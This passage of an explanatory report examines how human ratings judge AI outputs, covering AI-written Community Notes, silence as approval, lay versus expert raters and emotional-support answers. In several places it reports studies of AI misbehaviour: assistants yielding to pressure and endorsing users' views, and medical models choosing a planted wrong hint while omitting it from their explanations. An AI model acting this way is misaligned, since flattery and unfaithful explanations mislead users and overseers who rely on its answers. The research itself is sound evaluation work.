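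Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were also closest to neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. A model with a single dimension cannot represent a note that appeals to only one side of this second divide, so it treats the note as having below-average appeal. The result shows that "agreement between opponents" depends on which disagreements the model can represent. Andreou and Sirivianos do not claim that X should publish the notes it left out, since some may be less helpful.

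### AI-written notes on the live platform

Since September 2025, X has let approved developers run AI systems that propose notes. The notes are labelled as AI-written, and the same volunteers rate them under the same publication rule. Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) ran one of these systems from November 2025 to January 2026.

The system could only write about posts that enough users had already flagged as possibly misleading. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note. The system skipped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% because it lacked evidence. Automated checks then removed drafts with broken links, excessive length or opinionated wording. The system published 1,614 proposed notes on 1,597 posts for volunteers to rate. People also wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of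 these posts. Li and Bakker left out notes by other AI writers. In total, 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings.

Of the AI notes, 13.07% reached helpful status and 1.12% were labelled unhelpful, compared with 18.02% and 4.13% of the human notes. But the AI system had to wait for users to flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes received 22. The model's penalties pull the scores of notes with few ratings closer to zero. Li and Bakker therefore made several narrower comparisons.

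| Notes compared | AI notes rated helpful overall | Human notes rated helpful overall |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The percentages in the last row are low because this comparison discards most of the ratings. The AI notes in that comparison also had a slightly but significantly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18).

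Individual ratings favoured the AI notes more clearly. On average, left-leaning raters rated an AI note "helpful" 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% for raters near the centre, and 73% and 67% for right-leaning raters. These averages include posts that only the AI system wrote about, so differences between the posts could explain part of the gap.

The most direct comparison uses people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 21,978 such comparisons, they gave the two notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Excluding ties, they preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time. With only three possible ratings, ties are common even when a rater has a slight preference. Raters could also see which note was AI-written, and what they learned from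 the first note may have affected their rating of the second.

Neither AI nor human notes did clearly better on the platform's own scores. When Li and Bakker paired AI and human notes on the same post, the AI note scored higher in 52.3% of 1,020 pairs. When they weighted every post equally, so that posts with many notes did not dominate, the figure was 46.4%. Both figures are within the margin of error of 50%, although the AI notes' late start may have lowered them.

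Li and Bakker had no reference judgement of whether the notes were true, so the closest evidence is the reasons raters selected. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes and called them biased less often. In ratings that were not fully favourable, raters marked AI notes as incorrect 24.0% of the time and human notes 22.6% of the time, a difference that was not significant. They marked AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% compared with 25.7%), frequently because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The study is good evidence that people with different politics accept AI notes about as readily as human ones, or slightly more so.

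R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about publication. Of 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts over seven months, 18.0% reached helpful status, more than double the rate for human notes. R Street used human notes from the whole platform for this comparison, whereas Li and Bakker used human notes on the same posts as the AI notes.

These rates depend heavily on which posts are chosen. Miller and colleagues report that 10.4% of human notes reached helpful status in June 2026, counting notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a final label. In Li and Bakker's study, the figure for human notes with at least ten ratings was 20.9%. It is probably easier to write a successful note about a post that many users have flagged. AI writers can also improve their rates by being selective. The largest one, run by Miller's team, wrote 52%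 of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026. It monitors early ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

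## Can acceptance without objection count as approval?

Voting rules need votes, but most people who use an AI system never rate its answers. Some operators therefore rely on passive acceptance, counting an output as approved because nobody objected to it or changed it. Suppose a town clerk sends the flood report to ten councillors, asks for comments within a week and receives none. The clerk may record that the council is content with the report, but the councillors could have stayed silent for other reasons.

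### What silence can mean

A councillor's silence about a report means approval only if the councillor read it, checked the figures and found nothing wrong. Some silent councillors may have read all forty pages without noticing a multiplication error on page 31, and others may have noticed it but decided that a reply was not worth the trouble. The rest may have stopped reading after the introduction.

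Some participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions also ignored faults they had noticed in AI outputs. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT, found other reasons for silence. Of the 78 reasons it lists for not submitting feedback, 27 were that people did not know they could, and 21 were that they lacked the time or interest. Neither reason is evidence about the answers they received.

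Records of scrolling or mouse movement can help separate users who left early from those who reached the end, but they cannot show whether a user who reached the end checked the answer or missed the fault.

Copying, keeping or editing an output is different from silence, because the user has done something with it. Someone who pastes a paragraph into an email has probably found it useful, although they may be about to correct it. A further request can be an objection. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot, which implies that the first plot was not quite what they wanted. If the operator records only button presses, this user appears to have given no feedback.

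### What a silent user adds

Bayes' rule shows how much an operator can learn from silence. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are good, and users object to 10% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. If one user sees an answer and doesn't object, the probability that it is good is:

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 81.5%

The operator already knew that 80% of answers were good, so a user's silence raises the chance that an answer is good by 1.5 percentage points, to 81.5%. An objection is much more informative. Out of 1,000 answers, users object to 20 of the 200 bad ones and 8 of the 800 good ones, so an answer that a user objects to has only a 29% chance of being good.

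More silent users strengthen the evidence if they judge independently. Each one multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. Ten raise the probability from 80% to about 91%, and 17 raise it to 95%. The table shows how the result depends on the objection rates, again starting from 80%.

| Objections to bad answers | Objections to good answers | Good after one silent user | Good after ten independent silent users |
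|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 81.5% | 91.2% |
| 60% | 1% | 90.8% | over 99.9% |

The first row describes ten users who all stopped reading before the faulty passage. They are no more likely to object to a bad answer than to a good one, so their silence is no evidence that the answer is good, however many of them there are. If some of them read the passage but share a misconception about it, their silence is slight evidence, much weaker than the last column suggests.

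The last row is closer to a situation where people must make a decision. Zheng and colleagues' participants had to accept each answer or ask for changes, and those who received direct answers accepted 39% of the faulty ones. If such a person objects to only 1% of good answers, their acceptance is about as much evidence of a good answer as silence from ten independent users in the third row.

### How often users give feedback

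Papers on AI training often mention that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Chang and colleagues, who recorded mouse and eye movements, take this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models from users' dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues did not measure it, but state it beside a citation of a 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that sells software for analysing how people use AI products. Nebuly's announcement for a 2025 talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly*, puts the share at less than 1% and does not explain where that number comes from either.

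In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers pressed a feedback button on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations.

These are shares of turns and conversations, whereas the 1–3% claim is about users. The buttons were used in about 120 conversations, which could have involved only a few developers or nearly a third of them. Rates also differ between products. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that members of the public who talked to a Meta chatbot liked or disliked around 7% of its turns. Crowd workers who reviewed such votes agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, so even an explicit reaction was an uncertain guide to quality.

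A language model classed about 7% of the Google developers' turns as negative in tone and 1% as positive, so the developers expressed something negative in words more than ten times as often as they pressed either button. When Nam and colleagues checked samples by hand, their labels matched 85% of the model's negative ones. An operator who reads follow-up messages can therefore catch many objections that the buttons miss, but a user who believes a wrong answer will not object to it.

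### Failures that draw no complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how often conversations with AI are invisible failures, in which something goes wrong but the user gives no overt sign of it. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 in which people received free access to ChatGPT and let researchers publish what they typed.

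Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models tagged each turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI". Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short summary of these tags, without the conversation itself, to label whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted.

| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | – |
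| Failure, user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Failure, user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Some failures with a reaction and some without | 5,557 | 9% |

If these labels are right, counting a lack of objection as approval would have been wrong in 57% of the 86,811 conversations where users showed no sign of a problem.

But the labels are uncertain. GPT-5.4 repeated the second stage on 10,000 conversations and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 94% of the failure labels, with a kappa of 0.84. Both models were reading the same summary, so this mainly measures whether they interpret the tags in the same way. When each model read the conversations instead, kappa fell to 0.62. Agreement on the tags was lower still, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors. High agreement between two language models also does not show that the users would have called these conversations failures.

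The most common failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves with their problem unsolved and doesn't complain. These users are hard to tell apart from users who leave because they have what they need. Models that read the full conversations agreed on the walkaway label only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. That is probably the better estimate of how often users who keep talking let a failure pass, though the same doubts about the labels apply.

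Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The annotator still labelled most of the remaining failures invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. We don't know whether people now notice more or fewer of the mistakes that remain.

### What happens to code after developers accept it

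Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which makes sense because a programmer can run the code and see it fail. Programming also leaves a record of what people do with an output after accepting it.

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 AI code completions that 1,141 developers had accepted. An extension to a popular code editor supplied the completions and saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. The researchers compared successive versions to see what happened to the accepted lines.

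Developers abandoned 31% of the accepted completions within 15 minutes. In 21% of cases, their first edit removed the completion. After 23% of first attempts to customise a completion, their next step was to remove it. Most completions were eventually either kept nearly intact or removed. An operator who logged each acceptance as approval would have recorded the abandoned completions as successes, but waiting 15 minutes before logging would have prevented many of these errors.

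The 31% may not hold for all accepted code, because Liang and colleagues started with 4,110 developers and kept only the completions whose history they could follow reliably. An edit also does not always mean the code was faulty, since developers change their minds about what they want. Of the edited versions, 56% changed what the code does, but the categories do not separate corrections from new ideas.

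Among code that has passed review, lines written by AI agents seem to last longer than lines written by people. *Will It Survive?* (2026) examined 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects, all from changes that the projects had agreed to merge. At any given time, developers were about 17% less likely to modify a surviving line written by an AI agent than one written by a person (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). This counts against the idea that people accept AI code carelessly and soon have to replace it.

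However, survival doesn't necessarily show approval either, since a line of code may remain because it works or because nobody has opened the file. A file's size and recent changes predicted whether developers would modify AI-written code better than the code itself did. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses the more direct method of looking for faults that survive. It runs an automated code checker on files that AI tools have changed, then runs it again on the latest version to see whether the same problems remain. Everyone who accepted the code either missed the remaining problems or left them unfixed, although the checker can find only the kinds of fault it has rules for.

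### When users do express approval

Asking every user for a rating would not fully avoid these difficulties, because ratings also depend on factors other than answer quality, including how agreeable the assistant is and what users have heard about it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no special instructions. A simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

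They then recruited people through Prolific and randomly assigned each person one version. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after the assistant gave feedback. Participants rated the accurate version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Another language model graded the finished emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions.

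The version of the assistant that best resisted pressure was the least popular, perhaps partly because of its tone. Making the assistant more agreeable than usual did not significantly raise its ratings. The experiment does not show people rewarding particular errors, because participants never saw the factual questions and the policy topics had no correct answers. The worry about passive acceptance is that people have little reason to object to an assistant that agrees with them, but Naveed and Fain did not measure objections.

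Expectations also affect ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and a web page introducing it. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a more capable model than the one they were using for another third, and described a less capable one for the rest. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

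Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of people's work, as graded by GPT-5, depended on which model they had used, not on which description they had read. The amount their opinions changed was not significantly related to the quality of their work, but it depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in using it.

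The description may also have affected how much of the output people kept. In the acronym task, submissions from the first group were about twice as similar to the model's wording as those from the second (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). This difference is hard to interpret because only people with one of the weaker models could read an exaggerated description. Two-thirds of that group had the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of the other group had the strongest.

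Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards may measure voters' expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their evidence supports this for ratings of a named model, but it is less convincing for websites such as compar:IA, where visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing.

### Acceptance or rejection by default

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, editors presume that an edit has consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it. This presumption is weak because one objection ends it, and editors then have to discuss the change. If they cannot agree, those who want to include the disputed material generally have to make the case for it. Community Notes has the opposite default, because a proposed note stays unpublished until enough raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

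Each of these defaults leads to a different kind of mistake. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 answers were good, and each answer was seen by one user. Suppose also that users press thumbs-up on 3% of the good answers and 1% of the bad ones.

| Rule | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the user objects | 792 | 180 | 81.5% |
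| Reject unless the user approves | 24 | 2 | 92.3% |

Rejecting answers by default lets through very few bad ones but discards 97% of the good ones. That could suit a developer who needs a small, clean set of examples, but it would be useless for an encyclopedia with millions of edits, most of which nobody will comment on.

Default acceptance is worthwhile if the 792 good answers do more good than the 180 bad ones do harm, which is true as long as a bad answer does less than 4.4 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the operator had accepted every answer without showing it to anyone, the limit would have been 4. The user's silence therefore barely changes the decision, which depends almost entirely on how good the answers were to begin with and how much harm the bad ones do.

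A mistake usually does less harm when people can undo it. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of each page, so an editor can fix a mistake in moments by restoring the old text, although some readers may have believed it before then. A town that has built its flood wall too low cannot correct it so quickly. For an irreversible decision, the clerk should ask named people to confirm that they have checked particular pages.

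Silence is stronger evidence of approval when many competent people have looked. A popular article with hundreds of knowledgeable readers and an obscure one with none can look equally undisputed. A private chat usually has only one reader, who asked the question because they did not know the answer.

Objecting has to be easy, and people need enough time to do it. A councillor who can highlight a sentence and type "check this" is more likely to respond than one who has to write a formal letter. A week may be too short to read forty pages and compare them with the river records. Some faults appear only when people use the output, as with the code that developers deleted within 15 minutes. An operator who counts silence as approval immediately will miss these faults.

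Operators can estimate how reliably silence indicates a sound answer in their own setting by planting known faults in a test version and counting how many draw an objection. If testers report 60 out of 100, the absence of objections to an answer is useful evidence that it is sound, but if they report only two, it is almost no evidence. The planted faults need to be as hard to find as real ones, and the testers should read no more carefully than ordinary users.

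## How do lay verdicts compare with expert verdicts?

People can object only to faults they recognise. An engineer who reads all forty pages of the flood report will probably object to the flood estimate because it is based on only twelve years of measurements. A shopkeeper who reads the same pages may approve it. The shopkeeper would be wrong to do so, and would probably withdraw the approval after hearing why twelve years is too short.

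The engineer and the shopkeeper could also disagree without either of them missing anything. Suppose the report recommends a wall high enough to hide the river. The engineer approves, but the shopkeeper, who understands the risk equally well, would accept slightly more of it to keep the view. They differ in values, so learning more about hydrology would not settle the disagreement.

A gap between lay and expert verdicts can come from either group. To interpret the gap, a reader needs to know who counted as an expert, what each group saw and how closely the experts agreed.

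### Animations and programs

Lay raters come close to experts on qualities they can see for themselves. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to write code that shows a moving person as a set of dots, typically 15, most of them at the joints. People recognise walking or jumping in such displays without any training. The 53 participants, from universities and the general public, watched pairs of animations and voted for the better one. Two experts then judged a random sample of the same pairs. They were experts in language model research, which has little bearing on whether a walk looks natural.

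Programs are harder to judge by reading, but people can run them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where visitors ask for a program, receive one from each of two anonymous models and vote. The site runs both programs, so visitors can play the game or click through the web page before voting. The researchers asked two people with more than five years' programming experience to re-judge 470 of these comparisons. These experts ran all the code and could spend up to ten minutes on each.

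| Comparison | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 80.4% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| Animations, o3 against Qwen3-32B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| Animations, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.7% | 87.2% | 96.2% |

The original voters agreed with the two programmers about as often as the programmers agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.61 and 0.72 between the voters and each programmer, and 0.67 between the programmers. According to Zhuo and colleagues, the remaining disagreements mostly arose because both programs could run successfully but respond differently to input or errors. Which behaviour is better in those cases depends partly on what the user wants.

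But this is weak evidence about lay raters, because many of the voters were probably programmers. Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source software communities and also recruited 15 volunteers, 12 of whom had at least three years' experience with Python. Someone who has never programmed might judge a game as well as a programmer by playing it, but would have more trouble judging a sorting algorithm.

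The voters on the animations were closer to a lay crowd. They disagreed with the experts in 11% to 16% of contests, while the experts disagreed with each other in 4% to 5%. The disagreements between voters and experts largely cancelled out, so both groups favoured the same model by similar margins. The voters preferred o3, an OpenAI model, to Qwen3-32B in 61.8% of contests, and the experts preferred it in 63.2% and 64.7%.

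Running the programs probably helped the voters, although Zhuo and colleagues did not test people who could only read the code. In their tests of AI judges, 13 of 15 models predicted the human votes better when they received the results of running the code, such as screenshots, as well as the code itself. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting whether voters chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie rose from 54.6% to 63.8%.

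Voters see only part of a program even when they can run it. On the site, 72% of recorded sessions with the programs lasted 30 seconds or less. A shopping page can work perfectly for half a minute and still store its customers' passwords insecurely. The experts' instructions also centred on running the programs and interacting with the results, so high agreement between the two groups does not show that either would have found such a fault.

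### Translations

Anyone who reads English can tell whether an English sentence is awkward, but finding a mistranslation requires comparing the translation with the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examines ten English versions of the same Chinese news articles, two by human translators and eight by machines. The machine systems are long out of date, but the comparison of raters is unusually thorough.

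WMT, the translation conference, had ranked nine of the versions in 2020 using ratings from 115 crowd workers, who compared each version with another English translation rather than the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues then collected three more sets of ratings. Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 to 6, with the Chinese beside it and the rest of the document available. Six professional translators scored segments the same way. Six other professionals marked individual errors, and the researchers generally counted five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

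The table gives the rank that each group's average scores produced for six of the ten versions.

| Version | WMT crowd (of 9) | Crowd, 0–6 scale (of 10) | Professionals, 0–6 scale (of 10) | Professionals, marking errors (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
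| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Professional raters ranked both human translations above every machine translation, whichever rating method they used, but WMT's crowd ranked one of the human translations, Human B, last. The crowd couldn't see the original text, and raters who can't see it may mark down a correct translation just because its wording differs from the reference translation they were given.

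The fairest comparison is between the two groups that used the 0–6 scale, because they rated the same material with the same form. The crowd's average scores for the ten versions ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, and the professionals' from 3.89 to 4.34. The crowd scored every version higher and separated the versions less. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers were more willing than professionals to accept subtle errors. Part of the difference may also be random, because each segment received one crowd rating but three professional ones.

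With the same form, the crowd agreed much more closely with the professionals on translations from English into German. The crowd's order had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the order from the professionals' error marks, compared with 0.32 for Chinese into English (calculated from the published ranks). This is possibly because the raters were native speakers of the language they were reading, and many German speakers know English well, while few English speakers read Chinese.

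WMT's own ratings for German came from a mixture of researchers and translators, who were better qualified on paper than the crowd. Yet their ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the professionals' ranking, and it placed last a human translation that the professionals placed third. The raters' qualifications could not make up for the sparse data. WMT had collected fewer than one rating for every two segments on average, and the documents it scored differed from system to system.

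Crowds may also have done well on older translations because the mistakes were often garbled sentences, which anyone can spot. As systems improve, more of the remaining mistakes are fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older systems, and that their findings may not hold for better ones. WMT relied on professional translators for most languages in its 2025 campaign.

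### Summaries

Lay and expert raters have given summaries very different scores, even though a summary is in the rater's own language and the rater can check it against the article. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, re-analysed SummEval, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. In this 2021 collection, three people classed as experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

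The experts agreed closely on whether a summary's facts were accurate (0.798), less on its fluency (0.588) and least on whether it had picked out the article's main points (0.398). Crowd workers agreed with each other at between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four qualities. Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.247.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that the groups used conflicting criteria. This is plausible because the crowd workers agreed with each other, which random carelessness alone would have prevented. But alpha also falls when one group consistently scores higher than the other, even if both rank the summaries in the same order. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that the groups distributed their scores differently, so some of the disagreement may come from one group scoring more leniently.

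In their first round, the experts were less consistent than the crowd workers, with a kappa of 0.413 compared with 0.492. A second round raised the experts' kappa to 0.713. The crowd workers had no second round, so the comparison reflects differences in procedure as well as differences between the two groups.

### Emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a fault in AI answers that is easy to mistake for kindness. They took Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They then rated the answers for soothing (offering comfort), reframing (suggesting another way to see what happened) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's view of other people's motives or blame, or making the emotions more intense). "They clearly don't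 respect you" counts as endorsing, because the model cannot know what the other people think.

The two experts came from a university's professional counselling programme. The lay raters were 94 US adults recruited through Prolific. Each lay rater read one post and all three answers to it in full, without knowing that an AI system had written the answers. About three people rated each answer. They used a simplified version of the experts' form, which asked whether each of nine behaviours was present and how strong it was. Three of the behaviours counted as soothing, three as reframing and three as endorsing.

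Both experts judged 60 of the 90 answers. Chi and colleagues counted a behaviour as present only if both experts had marked it and as absent only if neither had, then compared the lay majority with this reference. The last three columns of the table show agreement on how strong each kind of behaviour was. Agreement between individual lay raters is measured with the intraclass correlation, and all other agreement with kappa.

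| Behaviour | Present cases the lay majority found | Absent cases the lay majority passed | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between individual lay raters | Lay average and expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The lay majority found 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. Everyone had read the whole answer, so partial views cannot explain the 12 misses. Lay raters made the opposite error with soothing, reporting it in 41% of the cases where neither expert saw any. A warm tone may explain both results, if readers mistake agreement with the user's story for sympathy with the user's feelings.

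The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 42% to 75%. Some misses may also come from misunderstanding the form, since a person can notice that an answer takes the user's side without realising that this belongs under "endorsement".

The experts often disagreed about this category. Their kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so two different counsellors might have agreed much more or much less. The 30 endorsements are relatively clear cases, because both experts agreed on them, yet lay raters missed two-fifths of them. The study has no reference judgement for cases that only one expert marked, and lay raters may have been as accurate as the experts on those.

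The lay average agreed with the expert average on endorsement at 0.41, almost the same figure as the 0.40 between the two experts. It would be a mistake to conclude that a lay rater is as good as an expert. The 0.40 compares two individuals, whereas the 0.41 compares averages, and averaging removes some of each person's random error. The formula given earlier for the reliability of an average shows by how much. Averaging three lay raters raises their reliability from 0.08 to about 0.21, and averaging two experts raises theirs from 0.40 to about 0.57. Reversing both steps gives the agreement to expect between one lay rater and one expert:

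0.41 × √(0.08 / 0.21) × √(0.40 / 0.57) ≈ 0.21

This is about half the agreement between the two experts. The estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation and every figure in it has a wide margin of error.

Larger lay panels would find only somewhat more of the endorsements. If the majority of three independent raters finds 60% of them, each rater notices about 57%. The majority of eleven such raters would find 68%. Specificity would improve more, from 86% to about 97%. These figures assume that every endorsement is equally hard to notice. If nearly all raters miss some of them, a larger panel's majority is even more likely to miss those.

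Two AI judges agreed more closely with the experts than the lay raters did, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 against the expert average on endorsement. Chi and colleagues warn that this does not prove the models outperform the experts, because averaging again makes it easier to exceed the experts' 0.40. They also caution that AI judges may share blind spots with the AI system that wrote the answers.

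Lay raters also scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the plain version, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, with no significant difference between them. In the full set of nearly 9,000 answers, however, the friend endorsed more than the plain version and the therapist endorsed less. Chi and colleagues infer that helpfulness ratings can hide a difference developers would want to know about.

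These ratings are not errors in the way the missed endorsements are. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, such as when someone really has treated the user unfairly, and they did not measure whether it harmed users. Someone could notice that the friend takes sides and still find the friend helpful. The gap between friend and therapist was also modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, so it might not have changed the helpfulness scores much even if everyone had noticed it. Still, the result shows why a high rating cannot rule out excessive agreement, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

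### Medical answers

Some comparisons cannot reveal lay errors because the two groups rate different qualities. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) showed five licensed physicians and ten laypeople the same 90 answers, which three AI models had written to questions from a medical forum. Everyone saw the original question and the full answer. The physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy, completeness and potential for harm. The laypeople scored how easy the answer was to understand and act on, and how much they trusted it.

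A layperson who finds an inaccurate answer easy to understand has made no mistake. Laypeople are better judges of ease than physicians, who may not notice which terms confuse patients. But a patient who trusts an answer is relying on it to be accurate, so high trust in an answer that physicians consider dangerous is an error that could have consequences. Researchers can therefore use the correlation between trust and accuracy to check whether patients tend to trust the right answers, but they can learn little about anyone's judgement from the correlation between ease and accuracy.

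In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues gave the same models 100 multiple-choice medical questions and added a hint that named a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. Expertise can make up for some missing information, but when an explanation omits the hint, even a physician who knows the answer is wrong cannot tell from the text that a hint produced it.

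### Recognising AI-written text

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a matter of fact, so a wrong answer cannot be a difference in values. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say which were AI-written. The experts were people who often used language models for writing, and their expertise came entirely from practice, without special training or feedback. The majority verdict of five experts was wrong about one of the 300 articles, even though some of the AI-written ones had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to disguise their origin.

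The public does much worse on a similar task. Lancaster University's *Text editions* page reports results from an open online quiz in which each visitor labels 15 hotel reviews as human or AI-generated. By 20 July 2026, the quiz's 7,066 scored responses averaged 64.8% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is for a vote and the other is for individuals. If five people judged independently and each was right 64.8% of the time, their majority would be right about 76% of the time, so voting accounts for only part of the gap. For a majority of five to be wrong on only one article in 300, each reader would have to be right about 93% of the time, assuming equal skill and independent errors.

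The texts also differed. Articles are longer than hotel reviews, so readers have more chances to notice something odd. Some of Lancaster University's prompts also asked for specific details and typing errors, which make a review look more human. People chose to take the quiz, and some did so as part of a training course, so they do not represent the general public. A fair test would give frequent users and other people the same texts.

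Practice seems to help partly by teaching people which clues to trust. Russell and colleagues found that their experts relied heavily on particular words but also noticed more complex features of the writing. Lancaster University warns that polish, repetition and formulaic structure may seem to reveal AI writing, though human writing can contain all of them. If lay judges share a false belief, such as that good grammar indicates a machine, they will make correlated errors that voting cannot remove.

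### Separating errors from differences in values

A preference vote alone cannot show whether a lay rater made an error or wanted something different. Suppose flood report A deserves 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for readability, while flood report B deserves 6 and 9. Each rater combines the two scores and votes for the report with the higher overall score.

| Rater | Report A | Report B | Vote |
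|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, for whom accuracy counts for 80% | 8.0 | 6.6 | A |
| Lay rater who sees the same qualities but gives accuracy 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 | B |
| Lay rater who gives accuracy 80% but overrates B's accuracy as 9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | B |

Both lay raters vote for B, but pointing out B's mistakes would change only the second rater's vote. An organiser can tell the two raters apart by collecting separate scores for accuracy and readability, or by explaining the mistakes and asking for a second vote. The explanation should stick to facts that the rater can check, since raters might otherwise defer to the expert and vote against their own preference.

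The published translation scores allow a test of whether the crowd noticed the same errors as the professionals but cared more about minor ones. Professionals ranked Human B second, but that result depends partly on counting a major error as five minor ones. By their marks, Human B had slightly more minor errors than any of the other nine versions. However, if all errors counted equally, Human B would have a penalty of about 1.4 points per segment, compared with about 1.6 for the best machine. A machine would overtake Human B only if a major error counted for less than a fifth of a minor one. No reasonable weighting makes a major error matter that little, so the crowd probably missed many of them. It might also have valued some quality of style that counting errors does not capture.

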